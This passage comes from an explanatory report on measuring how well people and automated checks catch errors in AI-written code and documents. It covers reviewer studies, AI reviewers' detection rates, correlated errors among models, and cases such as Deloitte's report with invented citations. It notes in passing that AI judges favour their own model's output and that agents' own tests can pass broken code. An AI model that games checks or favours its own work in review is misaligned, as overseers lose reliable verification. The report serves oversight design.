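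Balepur and colleagues also found that people who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 77.7% on the questions, while those who let edits through automatically averaged 61.5%. But one group had only seven people and the other six, and the file-by-file group had known more about web programming to begin with. The questions evidently measured something that matters in practice, because students with higher scores did better when they later had to extend their game without the agent, even after the researchers allowed for how good the original game was.

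Other experiments have had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues describe one by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers worked with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had delegated the coding. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that GitHub Copilot had no clear effect on how well 15 people understood an existing codebase. Eight scored lower with it and seven scored higher. Oertel and colleagues also describe an experiment with 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues. It found no major difference overall, but people who let the AI take the lead did well only while they had it.

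These results suggest that understanding depends on how much of the thinking people hand over to AI, not just on whether they use it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports an experiment with 55 students in which those who used ChatGPT wrote better programs but remembered less about them. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot over the next 48 hours, so the students with ChatGPT had probably taken in less from the start. If so, testing them sooner would not have closed the gap.

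Fewer experiments have measured whether people can find errors. In one by Oertel and colleagues, a chatbot cut the average time to write a program from about 25 minutes to under 15, and checking the program for errors later took only 30 seconds longer. But participants missed more of the errors in the chatbot-assisted programs than in those they had written alone, and people can't make up for errors they don't know they have missed.

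People had some idea of how well they understood their code. A rating one point higher on a five-point scale went with about 20% less time per error found. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings rated both of their programs the same, even though the group did worse on the chatbot-assisted ones. It is reasonable to ask engineers how well they know a module when deciding whom to test first, but their answers can't replace the test.

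Reviewers also seem to be less reliable on complex work, where they are most needed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. The researchers labelled each revision as human or AI work and varied how complex the code was. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. A detection rate measured on a company's simple modules will therefore probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in its complex ones, and labelling changes as AI-written is unlikely to help much by itself.

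Many participants in these experiments were students, and most of the programs were small. None of the experiments tested professionals on an agent's changes to a large system they maintain. A company can use the results to decide what to test for, but it can't use them to estimate its own reviewers' detection rate.

### What reviewers say they require

Most reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human and AI-written pull requests, apparently in the same survey that produced the list of what makes an AI-written change worth reviewing. About 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. The answers also differed on what counts as enough:

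| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the change if part of it can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves it anyway and records the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Reasoning through the critical cases is a sensible standard for reviewers who can do it, but the survey couldn't show whether the respondents can. A reviewer who doesn't know the tax rules may not realize that a critical case is missing.

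These stated standards are also hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that reviewers in 2025 approved a growing share of agents' work and commented on it less. Some people may be in both studies, because Rahman and colleagues recruited partly from reviewers in AIDev. People may describe the reviews they intend to do rather than the ones they do when busy. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-written changes reported a slightly smaller gap in trust between human and AI work. Either habituation or justified trust could explain this, but the link was too weak to rely on.

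Reviewers also want someone to take responsibility for the code. Unclear ownership would make 29.3% of respondents pause their review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written changes. About a third chose an explicit statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" as one of the most useful things to have before starting a review, again about twice the share for human-written changes. Respondents were no more likely to want a named maintenance owner for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, so they apparently wanted someone to confirm that they understand the code, not just a name to contact.

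*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman and colleagues, cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required people to disclose them, and 74% required human involvement, though a person can be involved in a change without understanding it.

Some practitioners go further and use what Tavantzis and colleagues call comprehension gates, which stop a change until somebody shows they understand it. One rule is never to ship code that its author can't explain. Another requires at least one person to understand each AI-written change fully before it goes live. Under a stricter version, the author must explain how the code normally works, how it can fail and why they chose that approach. One practitioner has set up an agent to quiz developers about the code it generates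 and stop them committing it until they can explain it.

These are proposals from blog posts and articles, and nobody has yet shown that they reduce errors. A developer can easily get around a gate by having the agent write the explanation. A quiz from the same agent is also unreliable, because if the agent misunderstood the task, it will mark the developer's answers against its own misunderstanding. A colleague can avoid both problems in a few minutes by asking the developer what happens with an unusual input and then running the program to check.

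A gate covers only new changes, and the person who passed it may since have left or forgotten the details. For existing code, one source in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues suggests a quarterly audit in which the team lists the files that change most often, picks out those with AI-written code, and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. Another source argues that companies should never track or report individual scores, and Tavantzis and colleagues agree, because engineers who expect managers to judge them on the results have a reason to hide what they don't understand. Finding blind spots doesn't require individual scores, since a unit's record can list how many available people passed, on what kind of test and when.

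## Deciding when tests, proofs and AI reviewers can replace a person

In some units nobody will find the planted errors or explain the code. To judge whether automated checks can make up for that, the organization needs to know the automated catch rate, which is the share of serious errors missed by people that tests, proofs or AI reviewers stop. Errors that people would have caught anyway don't count, so a check can stop many errors and still have a low catch rate.

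### Tests

A passed test shows that the code is right for one input, provided the expected result is right. It doesn't show whether the code is right in cases that nobody thought to test.

When an agent writes both the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can make both wrong. *TDD-Agent* (2026) found that most of an agent's failed solutions passed the agent's own tests but failed repository tests it hadn't seen.

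Agents' tests can also be too weak to detect broken code. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming mail. It chose a case where the program had already processed every message, so the function should return zero. The researchers then replaced the function with one line that returns zero, and the test still passed. Programmers call this technique mutation testing, and a company can use it on its own tests by breaking code on purpose and counting how often a test fails.

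People write weak tests too. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a small comparison of test files from open-source projects, found no large gap between agents and people in how strictly their tests checked results. So whether the tests and the code come from the same source may matter more than who writes better tests.

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. One was make, which builds software from its source code. It passed all the agent-written tests and went through more than 20 rounds of auditing by separate agents, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and the repairs took about another week. In another program, eleven options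 did nothing, although 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed.

When the researchers tested the finished programs with random input, a method called fuzz testing, the programs typically failed no more often than the human-written originals. But fuzz testing detects crashes and hangs, so it wouldn't catch a refund program that pays out the wrong amount. A company could test for that by running the new program on last year's orders and comparing the results with refunds its accountants have already confirmed. This would still miss errors in situations that didn't arise last year.

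### Proofs

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes a property, such as "a refund is never larger than what the customer paid", in a formal language, and a proof checker verifies each step of a proof that the code always has this property. An AI can write the proof, since nobody has to trust its author.

A person still has to confirm that the property is the right one. A program that never refunds anything satisfies the property above. A stricter version might require the refund to equal the price of the returned items minus their share of any voucher. That rules out the useless program, but it also fixes how a voucher is divided between items, and only someone who knows the company's policy can confirm that choice. AI-written mathematics has the same weakness, since a correct proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement.

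A person must also check the proof's assumptions. If the proof assumes that prices arrive in cents, it guarantees nothing once another service starts sending dollars.

Proofs save the most human effort where the requirement is much shorter than the code. A sorting function must return the same items in order, and a person can check a formal statement of that requirement in a few minutes, even if the function is long and intricate. For a payroll system with hundreds of legal rules, the formal statement could be nearly as hard to check as the program.

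### How many faults AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer gives an opinion, so its detection rate has to be measured, just like a person's. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 real changes that each contained a bug people had found and fixed. Of these, 1,000 came from open-source projects and 800 from a large company's private repositories. They asked AI models to review the changes without telling the models that there was a bug.

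On the open-source changes, Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, for about $3 per change. A model from about five months earlier scored 47.7%, so such figures go out of date quickly. Results were up to 25.5% worse on the private repositories, partly because only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowledge of the rest of the system or running the code.

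Across the leading models, the AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case every model approved a faulty condition because its intended behaviour was stated in both a code comment and the pull request's description. AI reviewers, like human ones, need a basis for judgement other than the author's explanation.

Other benchmarks give lower figures. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI reviewers identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best systems found about a third of known defects, though they used older models such as GPT-5.2. One commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of them, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that finds its AI reviewer's comments useful therefore can't assume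 that the reviewer catches serious errors.

The errors that matter most for a catch rate are those that have passed the tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 changes had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The strongest model at its most careful setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and no other setting did better. The models rejected good work in only 27 of 315 reviews.

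For 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so 45% could overstate how much the reviewers missed. The study comes partly from a company whose product relies on AI review, so the company had no obvious reason to make the reviewers look bad.

### Errors that two reviewers share

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, 20% of 20%, or 4%, get past both. But if the second reviewer misses 60% of what the first one missed, 12% get past both:

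0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12

Testing each reviewer separately wouldn't reveal the difference. In both columns of this table, each reviewer misses exactly 20 of 100 faults:

| Of 100 faults | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers find | 64 | 72 |
| Only the first finds | 16 | 8 |
| Only the second finds | 16 | 8 |
| Both miss | 4 | 12 |

The results from Yang and colleagues show some overlap between the bugs that people and AI miss. Claude Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, but 35.8% of those that people found only afterwards. Its catch rate for bugs that got past reviewers was therefore 64.2% rather than 71.9%. The later bugs may be harder for everyone, which is itself one of the main causes of shared misses.

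AI models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found 87% agreement among wrong models on questions about Colombian law. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

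*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. The formula is the one that reduced 20 planted errors to about nine independent trials. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were worth

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all be wrong at once. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. People often disagree about that too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

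Programs written by different AI agents can also share faults. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had various agents write the same missile-defence program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, in three programming languages. The researchers then ran a million inputs through each of the 48 versions that passed a first screening. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many versions made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

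Letting three versions vote still helped, cutting average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But if the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input in a million (3 × 0.000387² ≈ 0.0000004). A company that multiplies failure rates as if its checks were independent can underestimate the combined failure rate by a factor of hundreds.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have a different company's model do the review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. But this pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Yang and colleagues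 likewise found no clear advantage in combining three different models over running one model three times.

It also matters which model reviews which. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer could rewrite the author's solution to a programming problem but couldn't run it. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, their pass rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 broke more solutions than it fixed.

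A model can sometimes recognize its own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 of their own programs that a mathematical solver had proved insecure, and the models flagged 78.7% of them. All 89 were insecure, so a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%.

There is also some evidence that AI judges favour work from their own model or model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers 13,760 judgements of medical answers, models systematically favoured their own answers. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), every AI judge of complaint handling gave its largest advantage to its own model family. Neither study tested code, but nearly half of the respondents to the LeadDev survey work in organizations that rely on agents to review their own code. Those organizations should measure how many errors these reviews miss.

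### OpenAI's product with no manually written code

One team at OpenAI went further than most in replacing human review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built an internal product in which Codex, the company's agent, wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. The project began in late August 2025 and five months later had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven.

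Even at 500 lines an hour, reading all million lines would have taken 2,000 hours, about three quarters of what three people work in five months. Lopopolo writes that people "may review pull requests, but aren't required to", and that agents took over almost all the reviewing.

Codex reviewed each of its changes, asked other agents for reviews and revised the code until all the reviewers approved it. Programs called linters enforced fixed rules, such as which parts of the system could depend on which others. Codex could also start the application, operate it in a browser, read its logs and record a video of a bug before and after the fix. Few of the checks could block a merge, because the team thought waiting would hold up work more than correcting mistakes later would. The engineers chose the work, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and judged the results.

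At first, the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". It later wrote its standards into the repository and had agents regularly look for violations and fix them.

Böckeler, an engineer at Thoughtworks, objects in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that these measures mostly keep the code tidy and that the account lacks verification of what the product does. She also points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Her first objection is a little too strong, since agents did operate the application to test their fixes. But Lopopolo gives no figures for how many errors reached users or how many the agents' reviews missed, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from his account.

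The product's users were OpenAI staff and a few outside testers, who could presumably tolerate failures that a bank's customers would not. Lopopolo cautions that the results depended on tools built for this repository, and that nobody yet knows how coherent such a codebase stays over several years.

### Whether somebody has to read the code

*Human PR Review Is Next* (Martin, 2026) argues that reading code line by line is becoming obsolete. Human review never guaranteed bug-free code, and in Martin's experience much of it concerned style and egos. AI reviews are now cheap enough to repeat many times. He has made "I will not read a line of this code" a rule for his own work.

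He still writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished program as a user would. For a service that reports football scores, he would compare its scores with the real games. He also gives several AI reviewers different information. One sees only the change, another sees the whole repository, and a third sees only the specification.

Martin admits that it isn't safe to stop reading code, but says he accepts the risk in return for speed. He also acknowledges that all his reviewers can agree on the wrong thing if the specification is wrong, and that people used to learn a codebase by reviewing code.

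That last loss is the main argument for keeping human readers. Osmani argues that the need for review depends on how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people have to understand it. Someone working alone on a prototype can rely heavily on tests, whereas a team that maintains a system for years also needs review to spread knowledge among its members.

This knowledge matters most when something fails in a way the checks don't cover. Suppose a bank changes how it confirms payments, and a company's software starts sending every refund twice. The tests still pass because they use the old confirmations. Somebody has to decide whether to stop all refunds and which payments to reverse. An agent may find the cause faster than any engineer, but if nobody can judge its fix, the company will find out whether it works only by using it on real customers' refunds.

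Both sides have a point, because reading code is different from understanding a system. An engineer can approve every change without seeing how the parts fit together, while someone who skips most changes may still know where the money goes, how to stop it and what a correct repair would have to do. If a new kind of failure would be serious, requiring someone to pass a comprehension test and handle a practice incident therefore makes more sense than requiring someone to read every line. Neither is necessary for a prototype that nobody depends on.

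Yang and colleagues are more cautious, and think the evidence supports merging without human supervision only for narrow changes with minor consequences. They expect this limit to change as models improve, and recommend that each team measure its own reviewers rather than rely on a general benchmark.

### When a check may lower a unit's risk

An automated check should lower a unit's risk on the map only for the kinds of error it has stopped in trials, and only if it meets four conditions:

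1. A person who knows the unit's purpose has confirmed the expected results, the proved property or the requirements that the check relies on.
2. In trials on this unit or a very similar one, the check stopped errors that people and the other checks had missed.
3. A failed check blocks the change until someone resolves the problem, and the agent that wrote the change can't alter or skip the check.
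4. Someone repeats the trials after any major change to the unit, the check or the AI model behind it.

Suppose a company collects 20 serious errors that got past its reviewers in the refund module, and a new set of tests catches 18 of them. The estimated catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the cautious choice is to enter 68%. If the company then adds an AI reviewer, it should count only the errors that the reviewer catches after the tests have missed them. Two errors are far too few to measure the reviewer's catch rate, so the company should not raise the 68% until it has collected more errors.

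A blind spot has no human reviewer to catch the easy errors, so the trial has to include every kind of serious error, not just the subtle ones. If the check does well, the unit becomes less risky, but it should still appear on the map as a blind spot because nobody available could detect an error that the check missed.

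## Mapping work other than code

Outside software, an organization rarely has a dated record of who changed what. A report carries the name of whoever sent it, even if an AI system wrote most of it, and a spreadsheet may have passed through five people's inboxes. The organization can still map this work by asking people how they do it, one step at a time.

### Listing the steps

Suppose a pension fund is deciding whether to buy a toll road. Its staff use AI to produce a 60-page report, and an investment committee decides on the basis of that report. Someone mapping the work could sit down with the staff, go through the last report they made and fill in a table like this:

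| Step | What AI produced | Who could reject it | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the traffic | Spreadsheet model | Transport analyst | Actual traffic in past years |
| Summarize the contract | Summary | Lawyer | The contract |
| Draft the report | Text | Project manager | The forecast and the summary |
| Complete the references | Reference list | Anyone on the team | The sources themselves |
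| Approve the purchase | Nothing | Investment committee | The report |

AI output enters at the first four steps, but the fund accepts it whenever somebody starts to rely on it without checking it. The project manager accepts the forecast when she copies its result into the draft. The committee members see only the report, so they will miss an error in the spreadsheet unless it makes the result implausible. Their approval still looks like the main check because it comes last and they are the most senior.

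The third column needs names as well as job titles. If the transport analyst left in June and nobody has replaced her, the forecast is a blind spot, even though the fund's procedures still list her check.

The last column shows which reviewers can check the AI's work only against other work by the AI. The project manager, for example, compares the draft with the contract summary, which the AI also wrote. If the AI misread the contract, the draft will match the summary and both will be wrong.

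It's better to go through a real report than the written procedure, which describes how people are supposed to work and may not mention chatbots. Emails, saved drafts and chat logs can fill in what people have forgotten. Small steps, such as completing the references, are the easiest to leave out.

### Assurance maps

Internal auditors, who check whether an organization's controls work, already use a similar table called an assurance map. It has a row for each risk and a column for each team or outside firm that checks those risks. The Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *Coordination and Reliance* (2025) comes with a workbook containing a blank map, in which auditors enter how much coverage each team or firm provides. A row with little coverage is a gap, and a row with a lot may mean that several teams are repeating the same work.

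With an extra column for an AI reviewer, the pension fund's map might look like this:

| Risk | Project team | Specialist | Internal audit | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic forecast is too high | Reads the result | None since June | Confirms that somebody signed | Found 6 of 10 planted errors |
| Summary misstates the contract | Reads the summary | Lawyer reads the contract | Confirms that somebody signed | Not tested |
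| References are invented | Looks up every source | None | Looks up ten sources | Not tested |

The project team can't judge the forecast's model, and the auditors look only for a signature, so if the AI reviewer misses an error, nobody else in that row is likely to find it. The reviewer's result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. If the fund had only put ticks in the cells, the forecast would have three out of four and seem well covered.

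An AI column can therefore make a map worse. Running an AI reviewer on every risk costs almost nothing, so every empty row soon gets an entry, although nobody on the staff has become better at judging the work. Managers may welcome the filled rows. The Chartered IIA, the British institute for internal auditors, warns that people can react badly when auditors point out gaps, because the discussion turns to costs, changes in people's roles and outsourcing. Entering the result of a trial, or "not tested", makes such gaps harder to hide.

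AI can also affect the other columns. If the lawyer asks a chatbot to compare the summary with the contract, and the same model wrote the summary, the two checks on the map may share a mistake. So each human entry should note whether the person used AI and, if so, which model.

A summary of audit guidance by North Carolina State University recommends concentrating on several kinds of areas, including those where inherent risk (the risk before any controls) is much higher than residual risk (the risk that remains after them). A large difference means that the organization is relying heavily on its controls. If the fund lowered the forecast's risk from high to low because an AI reviewer checks it, the auditors should test that reviewer first.

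### How long a sign-off took

Review times are often easy to get for documents, because many document systems log when a person opened a file and when they approved it. At two minutes a page, the 60-page report takes two hours to read:

60 × 2 = 120 minutes

Somebody who approved it after four minutes had time for two pages, or about 3% of it:

4 ÷ 120 ≈ 3%

If one page of a 60-page document contains a serious error and the reviewer reads two pages at random, the chance of even seeing it is one in 30. A reviewer who goes straight to the forecast may do better, and one who read yesterday's draft may need only four minutes to check the changes. A short review time is therefore a good reason to ask the reviewer what they checked.

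Two minutes a page is also only enough time to read the text. If the report has 40 references and each takes three minutes to look up, checking them adds two hours. A four-minute sign-off is then less than 2% of the time needed to review the report.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients. The department published the report in July 2025. The Associated Press reported in *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025) that the review cited nonexistent academic works and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors. The first was a book attributed to a colleague, and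 he "instantaneously knew" something was wrong because he had never heard of it.

Rudge spotted the book because he knew the field, but anyone could have searched for it in a library catalogue. Other errors took more work to find. According to a journalist's query in letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the report gave one article the wrong title and used it to support a point about system design, although the article was an argument against excessive conditions on welfare. A reviewer had to read the article to notice that, and read the judgment to find the invented quotation. A large consulting firm could easily have done all of these checks, so the report is a case of inadequate review rather than a blind spot.

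Reading the 237-page report at two minutes a page would have taken just under eight hours. Reading alone might not have exposed invented references, because they look exactly like real ones. If the report had 200 references, looking them all up at three minutes each would have taken ten hours, on a contract worth about A$440,000.

The errors came from a step that few people would have thought to list, which was using AI to shorten the summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte explained that it had discussed AI with the client in advance and that the client had approved a tool for analysing the welfare system's code. The approval covered the risks of that tool, but the team also used AI for these two "publishing related tasks" just before issuing the report.

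Any expert who had approved an earlier draft would have approved a version without these errors. The approval no longer covered the final version, just as a code review doesn't cover commits that an agent adds afterward. Somebody therefore has to decide which late changes to a document require new approval. Even formatting can introduce factual errors, because an AI that completes a citation is supplying facts.

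Deloitte's accounts of its review are hard to reconcile. In the letter, Deloitte claimed that staff reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in an apology to the client, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Perhaps somebody looked at the citations without comparing them with the sources. The letter doesn't give the number of errors the reviewers corrected, so nobody can calculate their detection rate from it.

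Deloitte wrote that it had told the department the cause of the errors, but the department replied that nobody had told it AI was responsible. An organization that buys reports can't map AI use that its supplier doesn't disclose, so its contracts should require disclosure at every step, including editing.

CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract. Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but Rudge considered the invented quotation more serious than the false references because the government relied on the report to know whether it was obeying the law.

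### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Very few people can check a proof at the edge of mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

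Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that counts only the errors found within a day, so it is a poor estimate of how many the manuscripts contain. The withdrawals also show why a map should record which pieces of work depend on each other. If a company had built on one of the dependent papers, its experts could have checked every line of that paper and still missed an error in a paper it relied on.

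OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A specialist may need weeks to check a single paper. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results, which would increase the number of people who can judge them.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the manuscripts, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A formalized result has been translated into a language such as Lean so that a computer can check the proof. The catalogue puts a "Lean" badge on each group of papers that has Lean code.

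The badge is useful, but it can mislead in the same way as a tick on an assurance map. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn papers weren't among them. But in about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, while its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who saw only the badge could easily assume that a computer had checked it.

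Even when the code states the main theorem, someone still has to compare that statement with the paper. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all three numbers to be zero. Anyone who knows both Lean and mathematics would notice this error in two lines of code, but some statements take far more code. When Axiom's AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, the file with the statement drew on more than 250,000 lines of code. About 5,600 of those lines are the definitions that determine what the theorem means.

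The computer has thus reduced what people need to read to about 2% of that code. Yet Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups involved. Xena argues that the best evidence for the definitions is that the proof worked at all, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That is good evidence, but it doesn't replace a person who could find a mistake.

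Reviewers may also lack the equipment to check the work. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and running the check took a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. For work like this, a map entry should list the equipment a reviewer needs as well as the reviewer's name.

### The STOC 2027 rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had changed its rules for 2027 before OpenAI's release. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI, which has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The organizers feared a flood of submissions, a rise in mediocre papers, and talks by people who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work.

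Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, partly so that authors stand behind their work. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how. Under STOC's call for papers, every listed author must be human, and the authors are fully responsible for the contents.

An author can accept responsibility for a proof without understanding it, so each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the proof. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors overcame. The presenter must be visible and must not be AI-generated, although AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The organizers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn.

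The public list of submissions to STOC has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years. If the videos average 25 minutes, watching them all once would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The committee could do that, but it probably couldn't check every proof line by line.

The video tests comprehension, with the usual weaknesses of such tests, and nobody can interrupt the author to ask what happens if an assumption fails. But it may expose authors who understand nothing, and it takes a reviewer less than half an hour. The pension fund could run a better test in about the same time by having the project manager present the AI-drafted report to a colleague, who asks questions and checks the answers against the contract.

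### What carries over from software

The four conditions for a check apply to any kind of work, and an organization can calculate review coverage for reports as it does for code. To run a planted-error test, it only needs to put a wrong figure, an invented source or a reversed contract clause into a copy of a document.

The authorship metrics mostly fail for work other than code. Even when a word processor tracks every change, its history shows who typed a paragraph about the contract but doesn't show who knows contract law. The pension fund also won't change last year's report again, so it needs someone who can judge the next report more than someone who can maintain the old one. For this kind of work, each unit on the map should be a recurring step, such as summarizing a contract, and the bus factor should be based on the people who can check that step. If only one lawyer at the fund can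 check contract summaries and she leaves, every future summary becomes a blind spot.

Automated tests also work for parts of a document. A program can recalculate the totals in a table, look up references or run the traffic model on past years. But no program can check the recommendation to buy the road against a known right answer, because there isn't one yet. A fault in refund software may bring complaints within days, while an error in a toll road forecast can take ten years to show. An organization that waits for such errors to appear will learn very little about how well its reviewers catch them.

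Experts can also disagree without either having made a mistake. If one analyst expects traffic to grow by 2% a year and another expects 3%, a reviewer who accepts the higher figure hasn't necessarily missed an error. Planted errors work best for things that are clearly right or wrong, and catching them doesn't show that a reviewer can judge a forecast. For the few forecasts that matter most, the fund could have an analyst make a rough forecast before seeing the AI's and then explain any large difference. This takes longer than just reading the AI's forecast, but it gives the analyst an independent basis for judging it.

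Enforcement is harder too. A repository can block a merge until the right person approves the change, but nothing stops an employee from emailing an unchecked report to a client. The organization can put the block at a later point it controls, such as the payment. For example, the fund's bank could refuse to transfer the money for the toll road until both the lawyer and a qualified transport analyst have signed.

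## Combining the measurements into a map

A company that has measured its units has several figures for each, and a unit can look good on one figure and bad on another. To see which units are worst, the company can combine the figures into an estimate of how much each unit's undetected errors will cost in a year.

### The loss formula

Expected yearly loss = N × f × (1 − c × d) × (1 − m) × L

- N is the number of AI-written changes to the unit in a year.
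- f is the share of those changes that contain a serious fault when the agent submits them.
- c is the review coverage, and d is the reviewers' detection rate.
- m is the automated catch rate.
- L is the average cost of one serious fault that reaches users.

Agents put N × f serious faults into the unit each year. People review a share c of the changes and find a share d of the faults in them, so they find c × d of all the faults. Automated checks stop a share m of the faults that people miss. The expected loss is the number of remaining faults multiplied by L. It is an average over many years, so the loss in any one year may be much higher or lower.

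### An invented company with five units

Suppose a company has measured five units, and 2% of the AI-written changes to each contain a serious fault. Database migrations are scripts that reorganize the company's stored data, for example by splitting each customer's name into two fields. Report templates control the layout of the reports that customers download. The last two columns are in thousands of dollars.

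| Unit | N | c | d | m | L | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 200 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 | 46 |
| Login | 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 60 |
| Search | 600 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Database migrations | 40 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 200 | 128 |
| Report templates | 500 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

In billing, 200 changes contain four serious faults. People review 90% of the changes and find 60% of the faults in those, or 54% of the total, which leaves 1.84. Tests stop half of these, so 0.92 faults a year reach customers, at $50,000 each:

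200 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) × 50 = 46

Agents make 40 migrations a year, and a person reviews every one. But when the company planted ten errors in old migrations, the reviewers found none, so their estimated detection rate is zero. Migrations therefore account for more than half of the company's total expected loss of about $243,000, although they are less than 3% of its AI-written changes.

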